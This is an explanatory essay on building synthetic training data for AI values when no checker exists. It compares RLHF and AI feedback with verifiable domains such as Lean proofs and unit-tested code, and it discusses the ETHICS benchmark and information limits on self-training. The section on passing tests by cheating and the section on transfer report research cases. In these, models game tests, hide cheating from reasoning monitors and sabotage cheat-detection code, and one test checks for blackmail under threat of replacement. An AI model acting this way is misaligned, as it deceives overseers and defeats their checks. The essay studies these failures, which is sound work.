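# Synthetic Training Data for AI Values When Nothing Can Simulate the Right Answer

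## What simulators supply, and what is missing for values

Developers train AI language models on large amounts of synthetic data, meaning examples produced by a program or another model. This works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can also check which examples are correct. It is much less clear how it can work for values, meaning how an assistant ought to treat the people it deals with. For example, a computer can test a program that sorts a user's four hundred invoice numbers, but it has no comparable test for the advice an assistant gives a user who wants to cut off contact with her mother.

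A developer can check the answer to the first request by running the program. The output is right if no item is smaller than the one before it and the list still holds exactly the items it started with. Both conditions matter because a program that drops half the list could still return the rest in order. A few lines of code can test this. A developer can generate a million random lists, have a model write a thousand sorting programs, and run them all to get a huge set of examples marked right or wrong without anyone reading them.

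No program can settle the second. Suppose the assistant drafts two replies. One supports the daughter's decision and helps her plan what to tell the relatives; the other asks what happened and suggests seeing less of her mother for a while first. Choosing between them is hard partly because facts are missing, since she may have left out years of abuse, or a single quarrel last week. But even with all the facts and a simulation of the family's next ten years, someone would still have to weigh her relief, her mother's grief, what a grown child owes a parent, and how far an assistant should push back on an adult's decision about her own life.

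Sorting also involves choices, such as whether the order is ascending or descending and whether capitals come before small letters or are mixed in. But the user makes those choices in the request, or can make them in one more sentence, and the rest is mechanical, whereas the daughter is asking for help with the choice itself.

### Labels, checkers and proxies

A label is the verdict attached to an example, such as correct, incorrect or preferred. Ground truth is the standard that determines whether the label is right. For the sorting program, the ground truth is the definition of a sorted list. For the reply to the daughter, it would have to be a normative ground truth, which is a standard for how an AI ought to behave rather than a fact about how people or machines do behave.

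A simulator is a program that computes what would happen, such as a physics engine, a game, or a language model playing a person. A checker is a procedure, usually a test suite or proof checker, for deciding whether an output meets a stated criterion. Simulators and checkers are easy to confuse because games supply both. The rules of chess determine both the next position and what counts as checkmate. A physics engine only simulates, so it can compute how far a bridge sags under a lorry, but an engineer has to decide how much sag is too much.

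When no checker exists, developers fall back on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what they want. For example, a user's thumbs-up is a proxy for good advice.

### How preferences become a training signal

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) class mathematics as verifiable, and helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as non-verifiable qualities that depend on human judgment. For non-verifiable qualities, the standard substitute for a checker is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

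It goes roughly as follows. The model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such picks, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score. The usual recipe treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the pick. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

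and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded picks. The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning to write replies with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

If 70 of 100 raters prefer the supportive reply to the daughter, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether those 70 preferred the reply because it was wise or because it was flattering.

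AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model that writes the preference labels or critiques, often with a list of written principles in its prompt. It is attractive partly because it is cheaper. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias, and model labels the reverse. Human raters err in different directions, so much of the error averages out, but a model that favours long or deferential replies does so on every pair, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. The rule is useful, but bias is measured against a ground truth, and human labels about values look unbiased partly because human preference is the standard.

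Shen and colleagues' pipeline shows that replacing a check against the right answer with a prediction of human ratings can look like a small change. A common way to label one step of a mathematical solution is to have a model finish the solution several times from that point and mark the step correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. For a subjective quality, such as how engaging an explanation is, Shen and colleagues still sample several attempts, but a model judge evaluates each one, and the step counts as good if the judge approves of more than half. They tune the judge on a few human ratings to approximate the expected human rating.

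### Describing and evaluating

Even a perfect simulator of people, one that returned exactly what any group would say or do in any situation, would not close this gap. A developer might run it on the two replies to the daughter and learn that 83 per cent of adults in her country would approve of the supportive one. That would be a true description of those adults. To conclude from it that the assistant ought to send the supportive reply, the developer needs a further premise, such as "an assistant ought to do what most adults in the user's country would approve of". That premise may be defensible, but the simulator cannot supply it. If the developer asked the simulated adults whether assistants ought to follow the majority, the answer would only show what percentage of them think so.

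Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" as a difference between two tasks for a model. One is to estimate how often members of a population $\pi$ would arrive at each possible judgment $j$ on a moral question $q$, written $P(j \mid q, \pi)$. The other is to take a question and a moral theory $T$ and produce a judgment, with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of $T$. A model can do either without the other. Their example is a questionnaire that measures how much a respondent cares about harm. A utilitarian, who adds up harms across everyone affected, and a Kantian, who refuses to use one person merely as a means whatever the sum, can both score high on it and still disagree about what to do.

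Someone could perhaps build a checker for the second task, at least for a theory stated precisely enough. Kierans and colleagues report that nobody has yet built the shared datasets it would need, and they want experts from several ethical traditions to write them. Even a flawless checker would only verify derivations from $T$. Someone would still have to choose $T$, just as someone has to choose $\pi$ in the first task.

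LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make the same complaint about data from the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The results describe what players said they would accept. If researchers score a car's software by its agreement with the players, they are measuring conformity to a particular group's opinions. If they call that score ethical performance, they have derived an "ought" from an "is".

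### Three readings of "no ground truth"

People can mean quite different things when they say that values have no ground truth, and which one they mean affects what a label is.

The claim that nothing can simulate the right answer about values may mean that there is no fact to find. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state facts but are all false, because no such facts exist. The claim may also mean that there is a fact, but no procedure can return it on demand the way a sorting program returns a sorted list. Or it may mean that people make the standard, by agreement or by writing it down, as a legislature sets a speed limit.

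A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so they can accept that there is no procedure for finding the right answer, but not that there is no right answer. For a realist, a written standard is a proxy for the moral truth and may be mistaken. A constructivist thinks that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as the principles people would agree to under fair conditions. On this view people make the standard, but a company's document has authority only to the extent that it would survive the right procedure, which nobody can run on demand. The two kinds of anti-realist described above accept that there is nothing to find, but they can still adopt a written standard as a decision about how machines should behave, without thinking it true.

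Suppose a rater marks the supportive reply to the daughter as preferred. If there is no fact about which reply is better, this label only records an attitude. It can record that attitude badly, if the rater clicked the wrong button or would change their mind after a second reading, but it can't be wrong in any other way. Developers would then have to choose whose attitudes to train on, because no measurement could settle it.

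If a moral question has a correct answer but there is no procedure for finding it, a rater's label is a measurement with an unknown error. Adding raters reduces the random error but not the errors they share. Nobody can compute the error rate, because that would require the missing procedure. In image recognition, researchers can estimate the rate because a person can look at the photograph again. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an average of 3.3 per cent wrong labels in some of the most widely used image datasets. For moral labels, the evidence of error is less direct. It includes verdicts that contradict each other and verdicts that raters withdraw after learning more.

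If the standard is one that people have written, the label records whether the reply conforms to it, and anyone who has the text can check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's written standard for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that helps with the plan complies, while one that first raises the ethics of selling tobacco is a violation. A different document could reverse the two labels. A label is wrong if it rests on a misreading of the text, which cannot itself be wrong in the same way, although it can be inconsistent or unacceptable to the people who have to live with it. Its owner can also change it. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values. Any label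 that depended on wording the company has since dropped is now out of date.

OpenAI's reason for writing such a document is similar to the argument here. OpenAI holds that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in domains with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. This view is compatible with all three readings, and a developer can write down a standard without first choosing among them.

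LaCroix and Luccioni go further and conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible. They argue that if moral realism is false, there is nothing to compare the model's answers with, and if it is true, no dataset covers the endless rare situations that a deployed system will meet. I think the first half of this argument proves less than it seems to, because we can test whether a model conforms to a stated standard even if there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni more or less grant this when they recommend talking about values, and about whose values, instead of ethics. The worry about rare situations is serious. A developer who has a checker can generate a rare case and run it, but without a checker each new case needs a fresh judgment.

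### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) was an early and influential attempt to take moral labels from consensus. It introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short scenarios on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. People wrote the scenarios, so they are not synthetic data, but they show what treating shared judgment as ground truth involves.

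Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement. They also deliberately avoided divisive subjects. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong in ETHICS, even though firefighters sometimes have good reason to do it. This selection process would probably have excluded the case of the daughter and her mother.

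So the filter keeps the cases on which people least need advice. It also selects for agreement, not correctness. In a society where nearly everyone approved of a cruel custom, it would have kept the approving verdicts as its cleanest labels. Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Annotators in India matched 93.9 per cent of the commonsense test labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as a sign of some disagreement between cultures about the ground truth. They also collected about a thousand contentious stories and found that their models were poor at distinguishing these from clear-cut ones.

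For well-being, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by pleasantness, and the researchers trained a model to score scenarios with the same formula that reward models use. One such model scored winning \$100,000 above winning \$101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. These errors were easy to catch because everyone already knows the right order. We have no such order for checking a score given to the reply to the daughter.

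In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of three categories in the ETHICS benchmark. They disagreed with the workers on 19 per cent of the well-being pairs, judged that 17 per cent of those pairs needed more context, and found that 18 per cent of the items on duties tested only knowledge of what is physically impossible. The samples are small, and a philosopher's label is still a judgment rather than ground truth. The finding about physical impossibility is the firmest, because recognising that those items aren't about ethics doesn't require settling any moral question.

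ETHICS is still in use, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), and current models do well on it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had people relabel 500 items and found that three leading models matched the human majority 88 to 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. They treat the majority label as a convenient point of comparison and say that it is not moral ground truth. They also had annotators and models tick the principles that made an act wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' lists overlapped by 0.42, a person's and a model's by 0.35, and two leading models' by 0.69. The drop from 0.42 to 0.35 is modest, and the reasons a model gives need not be what produced its verdict. But the models' reasons resemble each other much more than people's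 do, which matters a good deal if one model is to label the training data for another.

In ETHICS, the standard came from the instructions to the workers, the choice of countries and the agreement threshold. It took people outside that process, in India and in philosophy, to show where the standard was doubtful. When a model writes the scenarios, the replies and the verdicts, it is harder to tell where the standard comes from and what could reveal that it is wrong.

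## Proofs and programs: synthetic data with a checker

Where a checker exists, as in mathematics and programming, developers train the model in a loop. They collect problems, have the model attempt each one many times, and run the checker on every attempt. They then train the model on the attempts that passed, or reward it for them, and repeat the process with the improved model, usually on harder problems.

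Nobody has to know a solution in advance, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in fifty tries on average. A hundred attempts will then include at least one success about 87 per cent of the time. The checker identifies the successful attempts, which the model can't do itself, and this gives the model new information to learn from.

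### From self-play to formal proofs

The best-known early example is AlphaZero, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave it the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability $p(a)$ for each possible move $a$, along with a forecast $v$ of the result, from $-1$ for a loss to $1$ for a win. Before each move the program uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations, and this search produces a better set of move probabilities, $\pi(a)$. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result $z$. Training then reduces

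$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term pulls the forecast towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's first guesses towards the moves that the search preferred. The next round of games starts from the better network. After about four hours on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then one of the best programs in the world. Its opponent was always exactly as strong as itself, so it never ran out of useful games.

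DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, applied the same idea to mathematics, with the proof language Lean as the checker. In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that other programs can independently check an exported proof.

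Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several versions. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training. The system tried to prove or disprove each Lean statement, and it could learn from a valid proof even if the statement didn't match the original problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, because a mistranslation would have led the system to solve a different problem from the one set. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

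### Verifiable rewards

Developers now train most reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a checker instead of a reward model. The checker is usually simpler than Lean. It compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and the checker gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training signal for an attempt is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

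$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a signal of about $+1.73$ and each failure about $-0.58$. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems the model solves only some of the time. A DeepSeek model trained this way, without human-written solutions, went from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition.

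The same formula works if $r_i$ is a reward model's score for a piece of advice. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for its reasoning tasks because it had found that, over long training, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A final-answer check makes mistakes too, since it rewards a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. Lean is stricter because it checks every line of a proof.

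### The mathematics results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

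About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without formal versions "could have issues". The next day the company withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level.

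A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, and Lean would have rejected the step. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, but we can't infer the error rate of the rest from that, because experts can't read 400 research papers in a few weeks.

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a result can now go from idea to checked proof. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. It says roughly that a wave can only briefly focus at its most extreme, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary differential equation, and that a Lean version followed a day later. The proof also settles the Kakeya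 conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing.

OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), where it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. It also can't determine which theorems are valuable. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

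These results are the strongest case for checking a model's work by machine, but they are weaker evidence about training, because OpenAI has published little about how it built the model. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that outsiders don't know what data the model trained on, or whether it used Lean while searching for proofs or only afterwards.

### What people still have to read

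Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A short Lean version that looks right to most readers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, and that failure would eventually reveal the mistake. A translator who accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet makes a more dangerous mistake, because the statement becomes trivially true and Lean accepts a very short proof of it.

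Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples.

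Reading the statement can be a large job. The start-up Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including about 5,600 lines with definitions that a reader would have to check. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would often make such a theorem false, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

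Axiom's usual procedure makes this harder to avoid. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the company's tool a problem in ordinary language, and the model both translates it into Lean and looks for the proof. A separate checker verifies each step of the proof, but it can't check whether the translation matches what the researchers meant. Mathematicians who read a formal definition usually agree on whether it is the right one. But if someone wrote a formal definition of a good reply to the daughter who wants to cut off contact with her mother, readers would probably disagree about the definition for the same reasons they disagree about the reply.

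### Passing tests by cheating

Programmers check most code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests cover far less than a proof does. If the tests for a sorting program consist of ten lists, a program that stores the ten sorted lists and returns them will pass without being able to sort anything. A model that can edit files may also change the tests, or stop the program before the tests report a failure.

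Reinforcement learning makes such cheating more common once it starts. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass and that 3 of those 4 cheated. All four get the same signal of $+1.73$, so most of the reward goes to cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI saw this while training a reasoning model (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to make programs exit early with a code that the test system counted as success. The researchers caught it because the model wrote out its plan in its reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

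Researchers can also measure cheating without reading the model's reasoning, by giving the model problems that have no honest solution, so that a model that passes must have cheated. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses three sets of such problems. Two take ordinary programming problems and require an impossibly fast running time or an impossibly short program. The third adapts an OpenAI job interview question and asks the model to build a classifier with a score no honest method could reach, which tempts it to train on the test data.

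*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead alters the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. This shows that a passing test is weak evidence about a model that has learned to aim for passing tests, though the model may cheat less often on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is available and may be easier. The researchers could detect the cheating because they knew that any honest solution would fail.

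### Simulated physics and real robots

Physics simulators are weak in a different way, because they get friction, the springiness of rubber and motor delays slightly wrong. A simulated robot can practise for the equivalent of years without breaking anything, but a control program trained this way may depend on those errors and fail on the real robot.

OpenAI measured this gap in an earlier project on a robot hand, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a program entirely in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another, and counted how many positions it reached, up to 50, before it dropped the block or got stuck. They randomly varied the friction, masses and many other quantities during training so that the program wouldn't rely on the details of one simulated world. Its median score was 50 in simulation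 and 13 on the real hand. A program trained without the random variation had a median of 0 on the real hand.

The simulator was badly wrong in ways that mattered, but a modest number of trials was enough to reveal this and show which remedy helped. This worked because everyone agreed on what counted as success, and a camera or sensors could detect whether the block was in the requested position. Developers who test customer-service agents on simulated customers can likewise check at least whether those customers behave like real ones.

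### Why the loop works

In all these cases, the checker's verdict does not depend on the model being trained, the check is easy to repeat, and people can find the checker's errors from outside the training loop.

The checker's independence matters because training reinforces whatever raises the score. If a model marked its own proofs, it could raise its score by marking more leniently or writing more persuasively, and the score would not distinguish this from better mathematics. Lean's kernel does not change during training, and it rejects a proof with a missing step, however fluent the proof is. If a model also writes the formal statement or the tests, the check is only partly independent, because the kernel or test runner is applying a standard that a model wrote.

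Verdicts need to be cheap because the loop uses so many of them. One pass over 100,000 problems with 16 attempts each takes 1.6 million verdicts. At Lambert's figure of a dollar or more for a human preference label, that would cost at least \$1.6 million, and a developer may want many passes. Automatic checking can still take a lot of computing, though. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is manageable for one theorem but too slow for marking millions of attempts, though training problems usually have much shorter solutions.

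The third property is the hardest to reproduce for values. Checkers do go wrong. In 2026, Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw in the kernel that could in principle let it accept a false theorem. But anyone can write a second kernel and run the same proof through both. If the results differ, people can trace the difference to a particular step and look up the rule of logic that applies. Similarly, impossible coding tasks can expose flaws in tests, and trials on a real robot can expose flaws in simulators. If two reward models score the reply to the daughter differently, a developer learns that the score is unreliable but has no agreed rule to look up and no physical test to run.

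### Does the progress carry over?

If progress depends on these properties, AI should improve faster where they hold. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that this is happening, with a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Relatedly, Marcus writes that the October results might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality at all.

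OpenAI's midtraining study offers some evidence against a strict separation between checkable problems and values. The study mainly tested the effect of fictional documents about AI behaviour, but it included a comparison model trained without them. This model, about the size of OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini, went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The researchers tracked its scores on seven chat tests of behaviour, including compliance with OpenAI's written standard, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and difficult trade-offs in subjects such as health and law. As training on checkable problems went on, scores rose on every chat test except one, which measured whether the model would resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Results were mixed on tests where the model acted as an agent.

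This result is striking because nothing in the training rewarded good behaviour towards people. One likely explanation is that a model that reasons better is also better at working out what a written rule requires. However, the evidence is limited because some of the tests use another model or a written rubric to grade the replies, so the improvement on open-ended tasks is measured by proxies. A model that reasons better may also be better at recognising when it is being tested.

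Shen and colleagues found another kind of transfer. They trained a single model to score the steps of a response, using data from both checkable and subjective tasks, and it improved performance on every objective they measured. Checkable tasks gained most from using the scores to search among possible next steps during generation, while subjective qualities, whose scores were noisier, gained more from training on several objectives at once.

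All of this is compatible with the argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, because skills can carry over from mathematics to advice while the performance gap keeps growing, as long as models improve faster at mathematics. The transfer studies count against the stronger view that verifiable training leaves open-ended behaviour unchanged.

It can also change that behaviour for the worse. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating and reasoning about how to hide its aims. When the researchers repeated the training with an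 instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

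## Training a model on its own selected output

A developer can build a similar loop for values, with a judge in place of the checker. The model writes several replies to the daughter who wants to cut off contact with her mother, the judge picks one, and the developer trains the model on that reply. The judge may be a person, another model, or the same model with a list of principles in its prompt. The loop is inexpensive and can run for many rounds, but it is not obvious how a model could learn about right behaviour from text it wrote itself.

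### The information argument

There is a simple argument that it can't. Let $V$ be the true standard of right behaviour, $M$ the model, $C$ the instructions it works from, such as a prompt or a constitution, and $D$ the data it generates. The mutual information $I(V;D)$ is the average number of bits someone learns about $V$ by seeing $D$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated.

The argument first assumes that $V$ is something we can be uncertain about, so that there are several possible standards and one of them is the true one. It then assumes that $V$ can affect $D$ only through $M$ and $C$. Once the model and the instructions are fixed, the output depends only on random sampling, and random numbers have no connection with ethics. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

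$$I(V;D) \le I(V;M,C).$$

The proof takes two lines. We can split the total information that $M$, $C$ and $D$ hold about $V$ in two ways:

$$I(V;M,C) + I(V;D\mid M,C) = I(V;D) + I(V;M,C\mid D).$$

The second assumption makes the second term on the left zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative.

Suppose there are two possible standards, equally likely beforehand, one favouring the supportive reply to the daughter and the other the cautious reply. If pretraining has left the model leaning towards the right standard with probability 0.9, the model has 0.53 bits of information about $V$ out of a possible 1. The model then writes labels that follow its leaning, except that one in ten, at random, goes the other way. A single label agrees with the true standard 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A million labels reveal the model's leaning almost perfectly and carry 0.53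 bits, which is the most that any number of labels can carry.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to repeated training. If each model $M_{t+1}$ learns only from the output of $M_t$, then $I(V;M_{t+1}) \le I(V;M_t)$. At best the loop preserves the model's information about $V$, and in practice it loses some, because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

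Li and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a judge to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a short answer, and to decide whether a reply met those wishes. The judge had no outside list of requirements, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, so nobody reading a single round would have noticed the drift.

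How much the argument matters depends on what $V$ is. If there are no moral facts, there is no $V$ to learn about, although we can rerun the argument with some group's attitudes in place of $V$. If the standard is whatever a developer has written down, $V$ is part of $C$, so the ceiling is as high as it could be. A model with the document in its prompt could then in principle generate data that conveys all of it. The argument matters most to someone who thinks the document might be mistaken, because nothing in the loop could reveal the mistake unless the model already had some grasp of it.

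### What the model already knows

The inequality sets a ceiling, but it may be a high one. A pretrained model's training data includes an enormous number of people arguing about estranged parents, broken promises and white lies. The model may have learned a great deal about what people think of such things without acting on it, because it has so far been trained only to continue text. Training on generated labels could get the model to use what it has already learned, without adding to it.

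*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It then trains the model on those labels, using none from outside. On a dataset of replies compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, this worked as well as training on the dataset's reference labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The researchers also used a reward model trained this way to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as a version trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

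*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applies the same algorithm to moral judgments. The researchers used it to label 4,000 examples, trained a reward model on those, used that model to label the remaining examples, and trained a final reward model on everything. The final model agreed with held-out human labels 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

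These results are good evidence that self-generated labels contain useful information. But the tests measure agreement with human labels, so they show that pretrained models have learned a lot about what people approve of. If most people are wrong about something, a model trained on their writing has probably learned the same error, and a search for coherent labels may well keep it, since errors can be coherent.

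Another objection is that mutual information ignores how much computation learning takes. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from games against itself. By the usual measures, those games contained almost no information beyond the one page of rules, because someone with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that the usual measures are wrong for real learners. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation alone can increase it.

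This objection is sound, and it applies to constitutions. A model might work out at length what a written principle implies for the daughter's case, and a second model could learn from the conclusion even though it was already implicit in the text. But Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't guarantee that the extracted structure is relevant to any particular task. AlphaZero's games stayed relevant because the rules determined who won. When a model reasons from a constitution, the only check on whether the conclusion follows is usually a model's judgment.

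### Adding an outside signal

The argument's second assumption fails whenever something other than the model and its instructions affects which outputs survive. The proof checker in the previous section is one example, and a human rater is another. If $S$ is such a signal, Li and colleagues show that the limit for one round becomes

$$I(V;M_{t+1}) \le I(V;M_t) + I(V;S\mid M_t).$$

The new term is the information about $V$ that the signal adds to what the model already has. Accepting or rejecting a reply adds at most one bit, and picking the best of 16 replies adds at most four. But a loop uses many verdicts, and random sampling keeps supplying new replies to choose from.

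Training can work even when the signal is very noisy. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether replies followed lists of requirements. When it scored each of 1,000 replies 16 times, it gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24 per cent of the replies. Training with this judge still produced a model that followed new kinds of instructions well, because random disagreements largely cancel out.

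Systematic errors accumulate instead. In another project, the same researchers trained a model to judge mathematical solutions, but accidentally took all the correct examples from Google's Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from a model that writes more briefly. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. The researchers could diagnose the problem because the mathematical problems had known answers. They list nuanced safety judgments among the areas where answers are hard to verify reliably.

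Mutual information can't detect this kind of problem. A judge that always picks the worse of two replies has exactly as much mutual information with $V$ as one that always picks the better, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. Training on the judge's picks doesn't undo it, so to find out whether selection helps, we need to look at which outputs it keeps.

### Model collapse

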